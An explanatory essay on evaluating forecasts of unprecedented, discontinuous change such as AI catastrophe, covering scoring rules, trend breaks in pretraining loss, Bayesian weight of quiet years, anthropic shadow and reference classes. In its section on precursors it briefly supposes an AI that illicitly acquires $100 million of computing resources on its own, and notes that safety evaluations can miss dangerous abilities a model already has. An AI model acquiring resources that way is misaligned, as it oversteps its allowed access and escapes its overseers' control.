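# Evaluating forecasts of discontinuous change when no track record exists

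## How completed programmes and ordinary forecasts are checked

A forecast of discontinuous change is a prediction that something will depart abruptly from its earlier course. Examples are a sudden leap in AI abilities, or an engineered disease that kills a large share of humanity. Governments and charitable funders need to judge such forecasts early, because most of what they could do about the event has to be done before it happens. People usually judge a forecaster by track record, which is a set of past forecasts by one person or method that can be scored against known outcomes, but no such record exists for an event that has never happened.

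Evaluators routinely compare what happened under a completed programme with what would have happened without it, and researchers routinely score ordinary forecasters on questions whose outcomes are now known. Both methods depend on conditions that an unprecedented event does not meet.

### Evaluating a completed programme

A programme here means any deliberate intervention, such as a vaccination campaign or a job-training scheme. The evaluator records a baseline (how things stood at the start) and later an outcome (a quantity, chosen in advance, that the programme was supposed to change). Wages rise and diseases recede for many reasons, so any change from the baseline may be partly due to other causes. To isolate the programme's effect, the evaluator needs a comparison group of similar people or places outside the programme. A lottery is the best way to form one, because then only chance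 decides who takes part. The difference between the two groups' outcomes is the estimate of the effect.

One such trial took place inside a forecasting competition. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at predicting world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers and randomly assigned them to different working conditions, including whether they took a short online course in probabilistic reasoning (Mellers et al., 2014). The project tested their reasoning and political knowledge at the start of each year as a baseline, then measured their accuracy on the competition's questions. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more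 accurate than the untrained ones each year.

Participants' own impressions are a poor replacement for the comparison, because they can get even the direction of an effect wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with the AI coding tools of early 2025 than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

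A programme meant to prevent a global catastrophe has no outcome to measure before the event, and there is no second Earth without the programme to compare with ours. If the catastrophe never happens, that may be because the programme prevented it or because it was never going to happen.

### Scoring a forecast

Scoring a forecast doesn't require a comparison group, but it does require a question that events will settle. Forecasters call this settling "resolution" and set the rules for it in advance. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* gives the example of an IARPA question about whether Turkey would free the jailed Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. Anyone could look up the answer on that date. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) describe a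 test for whether a question is well worded, which is that a clairvoyant should be able to answer it without asking what it means.

Many older predictions fail that test. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes the grant-making foundation's search for forecasts of ten years or more whose accuracy it could check. A 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was precise enough to check, but a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 was too vague because nobody had said how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Most of the forecasts also gave no probability. When half of someone's predictions come true, the result is good if they claimed 50% confidence but bad if they claimed 90%.

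Forecasts are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often events actually happen. For example, about 20% of the events given a 20% chance should occur. The largest recent check comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if an event occurs, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance. *The knowability of the future*, which covers about one million resolved contracts on four platforms, found that events occurred at roughly the rate their prices implied. However, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that political prices on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket were too close to 50%, so likely events happened more often than their prices implied. Feedback seems to improve calibration. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* cites weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether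 it rained, as an especially well-calibrated profession.

Calibration alone is a weak standard. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which tosses will land heads. A useful score must also reward probabilities closer to 0 or 1 when the evidence warrants them, without rewarding exaggeration. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe.

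The most common is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. The penalty will be (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not, so the forecaster expects

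*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term is the same whatever the forecaster reports, and the squared term is zero when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. The unsquared distance between forecast and outcome lacks this property. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

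The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero or negative, and higher is better, though some papers, including *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), flip the sign. Here are both scores for a forecaster who gave three events chances of 80%, 30% and 10%, where only the first happened.

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Log score |
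|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | happened | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 30% | did not happen | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 10% | did not happen | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Average | | 0.047 | −0.23 |

Answering 50% every time would have earned a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.69. (Some tournaments add the squared errors for the event and for its opposite, which doubles every Brier score.)

Squared error and the log score penalise confident mistakes differently. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the squared error is 0.98; at 0.1% it is 0.998, hardly any worse. The log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9 and has no lower limit. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders even with unlimited data, so choosing a rule also means deciding which errors matter most.

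Scores also depend on how hard the questions were. Open Philanthropy points out that a forecaster of sport or weather may have a better Brier score than a forecaster of rare disasters without being more skilful. A fair comparison gives both forecasters the same questions or measures each score against a simple baseline, such as random guessing or assuming a trend will continue.

### Tetlock's tournaments and the superforecasters

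Much of the evidence on how well people forecast comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* scored about 29,000 predictions by 284 specialists, who were overconfident and had difficulty beating even simple statistical models. Tetlock then helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which won the IARPA competition. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best combined forecasts beat the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%, and beat the other teams by 40%. Each year the project took its most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that they stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, year after year. If their results had been mostly luck,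 they would have slipped back towards the average the following year.

Researchers now use superforecasters as the standard for judging other forecasters, including AI systems, which have about caught up. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters', although the human forecasts it used for comparison date from 2024. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a more direct contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, in which ten professional forecasters outscored the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

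### Claims, forecasters and methods

A score can bear on a claim, on a forecaster or on a method, and discussions of forecasting often slide from one to another.

A claim is a single statement with a probability attached. The day before the US elections of November 2026, superforecasters gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning Iowa's Senate seat, while traders on Polymarket gave him 43%. Turek won, but this is almost no evidence about which number was better, because his victory was unsurprising under either forecast. One event can refute a probability only if it was 0 or 100%. With any other probability, the case for the claim has to rest partly on the reasoning behind it.

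A forecaster, whether a person, a group or a machine, makes many claims, so the errors begin to average out, but slowly. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), by the company that employs the superforecasters, compared the two sources over 16 races and gave average Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket. Those figures assume that the Democrat wins Alaska, which was still undecided. If the Republican wins, the scores become 0.108 and 0.130. A single race therefore moves each score by more than the original gap of 0.015, so 16 races are a weak basis for ranking forecasters.

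A method is a procedure that different people can follow, such as a training course, a formula for averaging opinions or a rule for extending a trend. If people who choose a method forecast better than people who don't, the reason may only be that better forecasters prefer it. The Good Judgment Project avoided this problem by assigning its training at random, so the training could be evaluated like any other programme.

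Forecasters, claims and theories have to be judged separately. A forecaster's record, good or bad, does not settle whether a particular claim is sound, and even a superforecaster can make a poorly supported one. Theories are harder still to judge, because their defenders can disown a failed forecast. Tetlock and colleagues describe two familiar defences, that the event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. The second suits predictions of sudden change, because if a prediction has no date, its author can always say that the change has not happened yet.

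### What a track record licenses, and what is missing

*Compromising improves forecasting* retells the story of Croesus, king of Lydia in the sixth century BC, who sent messengers to seven oracles to ask what he would be doing a hundred days after they left. The oracle at Delphi correctly named a stew of lamb and tortoise, and Croesus declared it the most accurate. Like everyone who uses a track record, he reasoned that the source had been right on questions someone could check, that the new question was like those, and that the source was therefore probably right about the new one too. Most of the risk lies in assuming that the new question is like the old ones, since one correct answer about a stew is weak evidence on anything else.

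Forecasting questions can differ in subject, in time horizon and in how often the event occurs. Subject can matter even within one field. Tetlock and colleagues found that, in long-range forecasts Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, specialists beat generalists at predicting which states would acquire nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts were for events only one to six months ahead. A superforecaster's record therefore supports a good deal of trust in a forecast about next spring's elections, but much less in one about an abrupt transformation decades away.

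An unprecedented transition has no resolved cases to check forecasts against. Sarma and colleagues note that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, has not arrived, so nobody has a score for predicting it. Earlier predictions about AI were mostly informal and vague. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 of them in which the experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed.

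Similar cases are scarce as well. As Mellers and colleagues put it, an analyst of the Syrian civil war cannot observe thousands of Syrian civil wars the way an insurer can count thousands of house fires. Other civil wars are few and unlike one another. For the question of whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, the nearest precedent Mellers and colleagues offer is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which arose in very different circumstances.

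Long-range forecasts also take decades to score. The 25-year forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1997 could not be scored until 2022, and even these concerned changes that the researchers had picked for being neither too common nor too rare, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years. Tetlock also asked in 1997 about the chance of nuclear war within a century, a question that closes in 2097. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which superforecasters and specialists forecast global catastrophes, included shorter-run questions partly for this reason.

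Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't reward honesty about human extinction, because nobody would be left to do the scoring if it happened. Suppose a forecaster believes that humanity has a probability *q* of dying out by 2100, and reports *p*. Under the Brier score, the penalty should be (1 − *p*)² if extinction happens and *p*² if it doesn't, but only the second can ever be imposed. The forecaster's expected penalty is therefore (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 0 for any *q* below 1. If people survive to score the forecasts, the best score will go to whoever reported the lowest probability. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group, is one attempt to get around this problem.

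## What makes a change discontinuous, and why the years before it are weak evidence

People use "discontinuous" to mean a jump in level, a lasting break in the rate of progress, or the crossing of a threshold. Judging a forecast of discontinuous change requires knowing which sense applies, because years in which nothing happens are evidence against some of these forecasts but not others.

### Jumps, breaks and thresholds

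A jump in level puts a quantity far above its earlier trend in a single step. The size of the jump is usually expressed in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, a one-step gain of 30 in a quantity that had been growing by 2 a year is a fifteen-year discontinuity.

If years have passed since the last measurement, the trend alone would have produced some of the gain, and the measure leaves that part out. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a research group's survey of sudden advances in past technologies, gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. An invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress, of which five years' worth was due anyway, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. In general, if a metric rises from *a* to *b* over *t* years and had been rising by *r*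 a year, the discontinuity in years is

(*b* − *a*)/*r* − *t*.

AI Impacts records a jump if it equals more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and calls it large if it equals more than a hundred. The group also judges, case by case, whether the earlier trend was clear enough to say that the new point falls outside any plausible continuation of it.

Whether a change counts as discontinuous depends heavily on the metric. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in their cost-effectiveness. Penicillin is one of the most famous breakthroughs in medicine, yet US deaths from syphilis show no discontinuity of even ten years.

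Whether a change counts as discontinuous also depends on the curve the analyst fits to the past. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 contains eleven discontinuities of more than ten years if the analyst expects linear or exponential growth, but none if the analyst fits a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

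A break in the rate can happen without a jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled car, yearly growth in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series. The two can also happen together. A superconducting material discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in maximum operating temperature, and yearly progress then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees. The distinction matters for anyone preparing for the change, because the lead over the old trend stays the same size after a pure jump but grows every year after a break.

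When an effect has a threshold, its cause can rise smoothly while the effect appears abruptly. In a lump of enriched uranium, each splitting atom can set off others. The reaction dies out if each sets off fewer than one other on average, and grows explosively if each sets off more than one. Adding a little uranium can move the average from below one to above it. Under a threshold hypothesis about AI or engineered disease, the danger is likewise absent until some level is reached and then appears suddenly. The size of such a change can't be measured in years of prior progress, because that would require dividing by the earlier rate of harm, which was zero.

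### Has the trend in AI training broken?

It can be hard to tell whether a trend has broken even with the numbers in hand. A recent example comes from OpenAI, whose language models first learn to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. This stage is called pretraining, and the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average penalty on those predictions. It is the log score with the sign flipped, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026).

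In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed loss figures for 13 models on behalf of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

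Measured in years of progress at the old rate, this change is still modest. The loss falls by about 0.117 over nine months on the steeper line, a drop that would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate, so by November 2026 the fitted line was about four and a half years ahead of the old trend. If the new rate holds, the lead will pass ten years in the autumn of 2027. Even then, AI Impacts' method might not detect a discontinuity, because it compares each new point with the one before it and this lead is building up over several models.

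Some of the apparent break could come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger thezvi notes that the sample of code is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though thezvi doubts it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model predicts, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so if nobody corrected for the change, it could have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the old rate look too slow. METR's estimates of the speed-up also range from four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

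A real break may still be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research all at once. The figures are consistent with this, since thezvi points out that little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If so, the earlier decline of 0.022 a year was a slump, and the recent fall is mostly catching up. Data from Anthropic, a rival company, lend this some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and that one reason may be that it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The next few models should help to settle the question, because the decline should slow again if OpenAI was catching up, but not if the break is lasting.

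Tests of what the models can do show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll reports that METR found none in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI ability into one score, or in METR's own index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, two years earlier, when OpenAI's loss was hardly moving. It also reports a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports no acceleration in an index built from a set of coding problems, where a single straight line fits best.

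Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the mismatch. In this later stage of training, models practise solving problems, which can make them far more capable without making them better at predicting text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on this stage.

Even on a single index, the date of the break varies by company. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but because each led the field after its own acceleration, the industry-wide line could look as if AI progress had accelerated twice. It can also be hard to separate a jump in scores from a change in slope. dprkay (2026) finds in *dprkay's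 Shortform* that scores for Anthropic's models fit a jump when the company's largest model family arrived, together with a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards.

Someone who predicted in 2025 that AI progress would speed up sharply in 2026 was therefore right if progress is measured by OpenAI's loss and wrong if it is measured by the ECI. A forecast of a discontinuity can be scored only if the forecaster specifies in advance the metric, the earlier trend and the size of the departure from it.

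### What quiet years can test

Before an unprecedented event, the record consists of years in which it did not happen. How much these years count against a forecast depends on how likely they would be if the forecast were right.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it gave to what people went on to observe. Bayes' rule says how to use it to compare two hypotheses:

odds afterwards = odds before × (likelihood of one ÷ likelihood of the other).

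Suppose a catastrophe has a constant 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is then 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. If there is no danger at all, ten quiet years are certain. Someone who initially thought these two hypotheses equally probable should give the 1% hazard a probability of 47% after ten quiet years and 27% after a hundred. Each quiet year is therefore only weak evidence against a constant hazard, unless the hazard is large.

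| Hypothesis | 10 quiet years | 50 quiet years | 100 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance every year | 0.349 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 1% chance every year | 0.904 | 0.605 | 0.366 |
| 0.1% chance every year | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.905 |
| Danger only above a level not yet reached | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No danger | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Quiet years are just as certain under the threshold hypothesis as under "no danger". The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds between the two hypotheses stay where they started, however long the quiet lasts. The uneventful record supports neither the sceptic nor the person who expects a threshold.

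Quiet years become stronger evidence against the danger once the believer says where the threshold is. Suppose they expect the world to cross it within twenty years and think every year equally likely. Ten quiet years then have a probability of 0.5 on their view, compared with 1 if there is no danger. If the two views started at even odds, the believer's view now has odds of one to two, or a probability of one third. A believer who raises the threshold after every quiet year avoids this drop, but only by falling back on the claim that the event will happen eventually.

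### The argument that such probabilities depend on the forecaster's framework

The February 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* builds a general argument on this kind of arithmetic. It defines a probability as canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks would give about the same figure from the available evidence. According to the essay, the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, so a figure such as 15% would mostly reflect the framework of the person who gave it.

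The argument starts from priors, the probabilities people hold before they see the evidence. Simpler explanations usually get higher priors, but which explanations are simple depends on the framework. In the essay's example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared building superhuman AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another well-known writer on AI risk, answered with a parable in which the AI is an incoming asteroid. Catastrophe is the simple default in Yudkowsky's framework, but it may take a long and awkward story to describe in Bostrom's.

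The essay's next premise is that we cannot use the evidence so far to choose between the frameworks. Another year of AI development without a catastrophe is about equally likely under both, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 and the priors barely change. The essay calls this evidential screening.

The essay argues that averaging over many hypotheses, including moderate ones, does not reliably steady a forecast, because a change of framework makes whole families of hypotheses simpler or more complicated at once. Suppose the high-risk family puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the low-risk family puts it at 1%. A forecaster whose framework gives the high-risk family 90% of the weight gets an average of about 45%, while one whose framework gives it 10% gets about 6%. The essay derives a limit on this disagreement from how hard it is to translate one framework into the other.

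The last premise is that when evidence does not fit both views equally well, the two sides may read it in opposite directions, which the essay calls differential screening. Suppose a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws in software. One side concludes that AI is outrunning human control and raises its estimate of the danger. The other expects the scare to bring regulation in time and lowers its estimate. If most new evidence widens the gap in this way, the two sides never converge, and if slightly less than half of it does, they converge far too slowly to help anyone decide what to do.

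The screening premise is correct for a hypothesis that predicts nothing unusual before the catastrophe, but not for a threshold hypothesis that also predicts precursors, meaning milder events on the way to the threshold. Suppose no catastrophe has happened yet, and believers think there was a 60% chance that some precursor would have appeared by now, while sceptics put that chance at 10%. If one has appeared, the odds on the believers' view rise sixfold. If none has, the likelihoods are 0.4 and 0.9, and the odds fall to 44% of what they were.

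The essay accepts this and recommends that rival camps resolve their disagreement by agreeing in advance on a precursor and on which way it would shift their views. One suggested precursor is an AI system that acquires $100 million of computing resources illicitly and on its own. The essay's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would not change the priors therefore applies only to hypotheses without observable precursors.

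Some threshold hypotheses may be of that kind. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that AI companies' safety policies assume that precursors exist and that testers will detect them before the dangerous abilities arrive. But a dangerous ability may arrive after its precursor and before the next round of tests, or one breakthrough may produce both at once. Testers can also miss an ability that a model already has. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain type. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

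Doubts like these make the absence of precursors weaker evidence. If believers think there was only a 20% chance of a visible precursor by now, its absence leaves the odds that they are right at 89% of what they were, instead of 44%. But a precursor, if one does appear, will then only double those odds.

The premise about opposite readings has less support. It depends on how much of the evidence the two sides dispute, which the essay does not estimate. The essay's example is hypothetical, and Bostrom's paper works through probabilities of catastrophe from 1% to 99% without defending any one of them. Opposite readings also tend to rest on further, testable claims. For example, if the discovery of security flaws makes the world safer by prompting regulation, a few years without any regulation would count against that reading.

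Some writers define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no one could ever confirm that a loss was permanent, since a recovery might still come later. The essay proves that any rule for settling the question after a finite time must misclassify some possible futures. Forecasters can avoid the problem by asking about something narrower, such as the number of deaths by a certain year, but they are then forecasting a different event.

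### Why asteroids are different

The essay's example of a canonical probability is the chance that an asteroid will cause human extinction. No human has seen an impact on that scale, but astronomers can track asteroids' orbits and use known physics to calculate which might hit the Earth. Astronomers who start with different estimates move towards the same answer when they see the same data.

Small impacts are also evidence about large ones, because the same process produces both. Small impacts are far more common, and surveys and craters show how quickly the numbers fall as size increases. Astronomers therefore do not have to rely on a century without a large impact, which is weak evidence about the risk.

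The method is much weaker when the data stop a long way short of the event. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal applies it to terrorism. Researchers had compiled more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years and found that deadlier attacks are rarer in a regular pattern called a power law. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next fifty years, a figure titotal advises readers not to take seriously. The pattern holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the extension runs ten million times further. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the answer at least a thousand times smaller, and the slope varied a good deal even within the fifty years.

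A similar count of deaths caused by AI would be even less useful. It would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but only from today's AI systems. Extrapolating from small harms to large ones works when both have the same cause, and under a threshold hypothesis they don't. Even the asteroid data cover only part of the question, because nobody has a record of attempts to deflect an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

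### Survivors always see a record without extinction

Even a long record can't include the extinction of the species studying it, however great the danger was, because only a species that survived can study its past. This is an observation selection effect, which means the evidence is limited by the conditions needed for someone to observe it.

The effect came up when some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven might destroy the Earth. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* criticises attempts to infer from the Earth's long survival that such disasters are rare. It instead limits their likely rate using the Earth's age compared with that of other planets. If planet-destroying catastrophes were common, most observers would live early in cosmic history, before one had reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that natural catastrophes of this kind happen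 less than about once in a billion years.

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom apply the idea to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. They argue that estimates based on past frequencies are systematically too low for any catastrophe that tends to destroy its observers. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could have survived to see.

An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), illustrates the effect with a toy model. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability *P* in some period and that observers survive it with probability *Q*. The worlds that still have observers at the end are those where it did not happen, with probability 1 − *P*, and those where it happened and they survived, with probability *PQ*. The share of these worlds with a catastrophe in their past is

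*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* and *Q* are both 10%, this comes to 1.1%. Survivors who estimate the risk from their history without correcting for their survival would underestimate it by a factor of about nine. This factor, which the paper calls the anthropic overconfidence parameter, grows without limit as survival becomes less likely.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the unobservable histories bias estimates of risk at all. The dispute depends largely on whether people may count their own survival as evidence. If they may, the probability of being alive after a quiet period is 1 − *P*, the same likelihood as for any ordinary event, and no correction is needed. If they must take their survival for granted, the likelihood becomes (1 − *P*)/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). For a catastrophe that kills everyone, *Q* is zero and the likelihood is 1 whatever the risk was,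 so the quiet period gives them no evidence about the risk.

A well-known thought experiment suggests that we should not take survival for granted just because nobody could have observed anything else. A prisoner who survives a firing squad has strong grounds to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, even though he could never have observed his own death. *Anthropically Blind* makes a similar point about a fictional character who has watched herself survive 1,079 times and so has a great deal of evidence that something is protecting her. It also objects that the shadow argument is reflectively inconsistent, meaning that people planning ahead would not choose to reason that way later. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, another critical forum post, opens by describing its own conclusion as extremely uncertain.

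The dispute over whether survival counts as evidence matters less than it seems for asteroids, because the Moon has its own record of impacts, and an impact there leaves people on Earth alive to count it. The dispute also matters little for new technologies, because their record is so short. Ten years without extinction multiply the odds that the yearly risk is a constant 1%, rather than zero, by 0.904 if survival counts as evidence and by 1 if it doesn't. If the risk begins only at a threshold that nobody has reached, the factor is 1 either way.

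## Borrowing a record from similar events

When an event has no track record, forecasters can base a starting estimate on similar events in the past. For an AI catastrophe, they can use the record of inventions, extinctions and economic revolutions. The hard part is deciding which events are similar. Forecasters call the set they choose a reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it a base rate.

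### The reference class problem

Every event belongs to many classes, and their base rates differ. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 20-year-old woman in a quiet town is to crash her car next year. If 9% of 20-year-olds crash each year and 3% of drivers in her town do, both figures apply to her, and the data don't determine which one is her probability of crashing.

The insurer could look only at 20-year-olds in the town, but there may be just a dozen of them. Each added detail, such as her car or her eyesight, makes the class more like her and leaves fewer people in it. Eventually she is the only member, and the class has no record.

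Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects the other main definitions of probability as well as the one based on frequency. In Hájek's view, the basic notion is the probability of one thing given another, so the question "How likely is a crash?" is incomplete until someone says what to take as given.

An insurer with a million customers can at least adjust its figures until they match the crash rate it sees in each group. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a 2025 philosophy paper, argues more generally that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who predicts many probabilities at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A forecast of an AI catastrophe is an individual case, so this limit would apply to it.

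### The outside view

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that people tend to treat their problems as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past. They call a forecast built from the details of the case an inside view, and one built from a reference class an outside view.

Their best-known example, which the forum post *Kahneman's planning anecdote* reproduces, is a team that Daniel Kahneman joined in Israel to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision-making. In 1976, after about a year's work, each member wrote down how long they needed to finish a draft, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the others had all taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average.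 The members ignored the forecast, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

Planners now use the method routinely. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association's 2005 advice to use reference classes alongside the usual engineering estimates. But the curriculum team's case was easy because its expert could remember a number of similar projects, and nobody in the room disputed that they were similar.

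People disagree about which past events to compare AI to. Those who expect a disaster compare it to the arrival of humans among the other animals, while those who don't expect one compare it to earlier inventions that caused needless alarm. Critics call this exchange "reference class tennis" because each side responds with the reference class that suits it and the argument makes no progress.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a rough survey of base rates for AI disaster, Freitas-Groff (2023) finds the complaint informative but not fatal. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of their base rates suggests a reasonable range. The exercise also shows which class someone must rely on to reach a very high or very low number. This last benefit seems the most secure because it doesn't require a complete list of classes, whereas the spread can widen or narrow as classes are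 added.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, which measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, wanted a base rate for sudden advances that could serve as a starting point for AI. The group gathered candidates from its own knowledge, online searches and outsiders' suggestions, and then looked for numerical records of each. It ended up with 21 case studies and 38 trends. (Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, an update on the same project, counts 37.)

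Twenty of the 38 trends contained a jump of more than ten years, and 12 contained a jump of more than a hundred years that clearly broke with the past. Ten events produced these large, clear jumps:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first working transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second such cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
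- the Paris Gun, a giant German cannon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- the superconductor of 1987

Two of the case studies came from AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years' progress. One covered the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other covered the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, although the trend before AlexNet covered only two years.

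The transatlantic telegraph shows how narrow a jump can be. Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The first cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. For a 140-character message, this was 2,085 years ahead of the trend. But Grace calculates that a ship would still have been faster for messages over about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month.

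The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But no plane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles without stopping until 1919, when planes were about four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing the Atlantic therefore jumped in a single day, even though the speed of planes had improved steadily over sixteen years.

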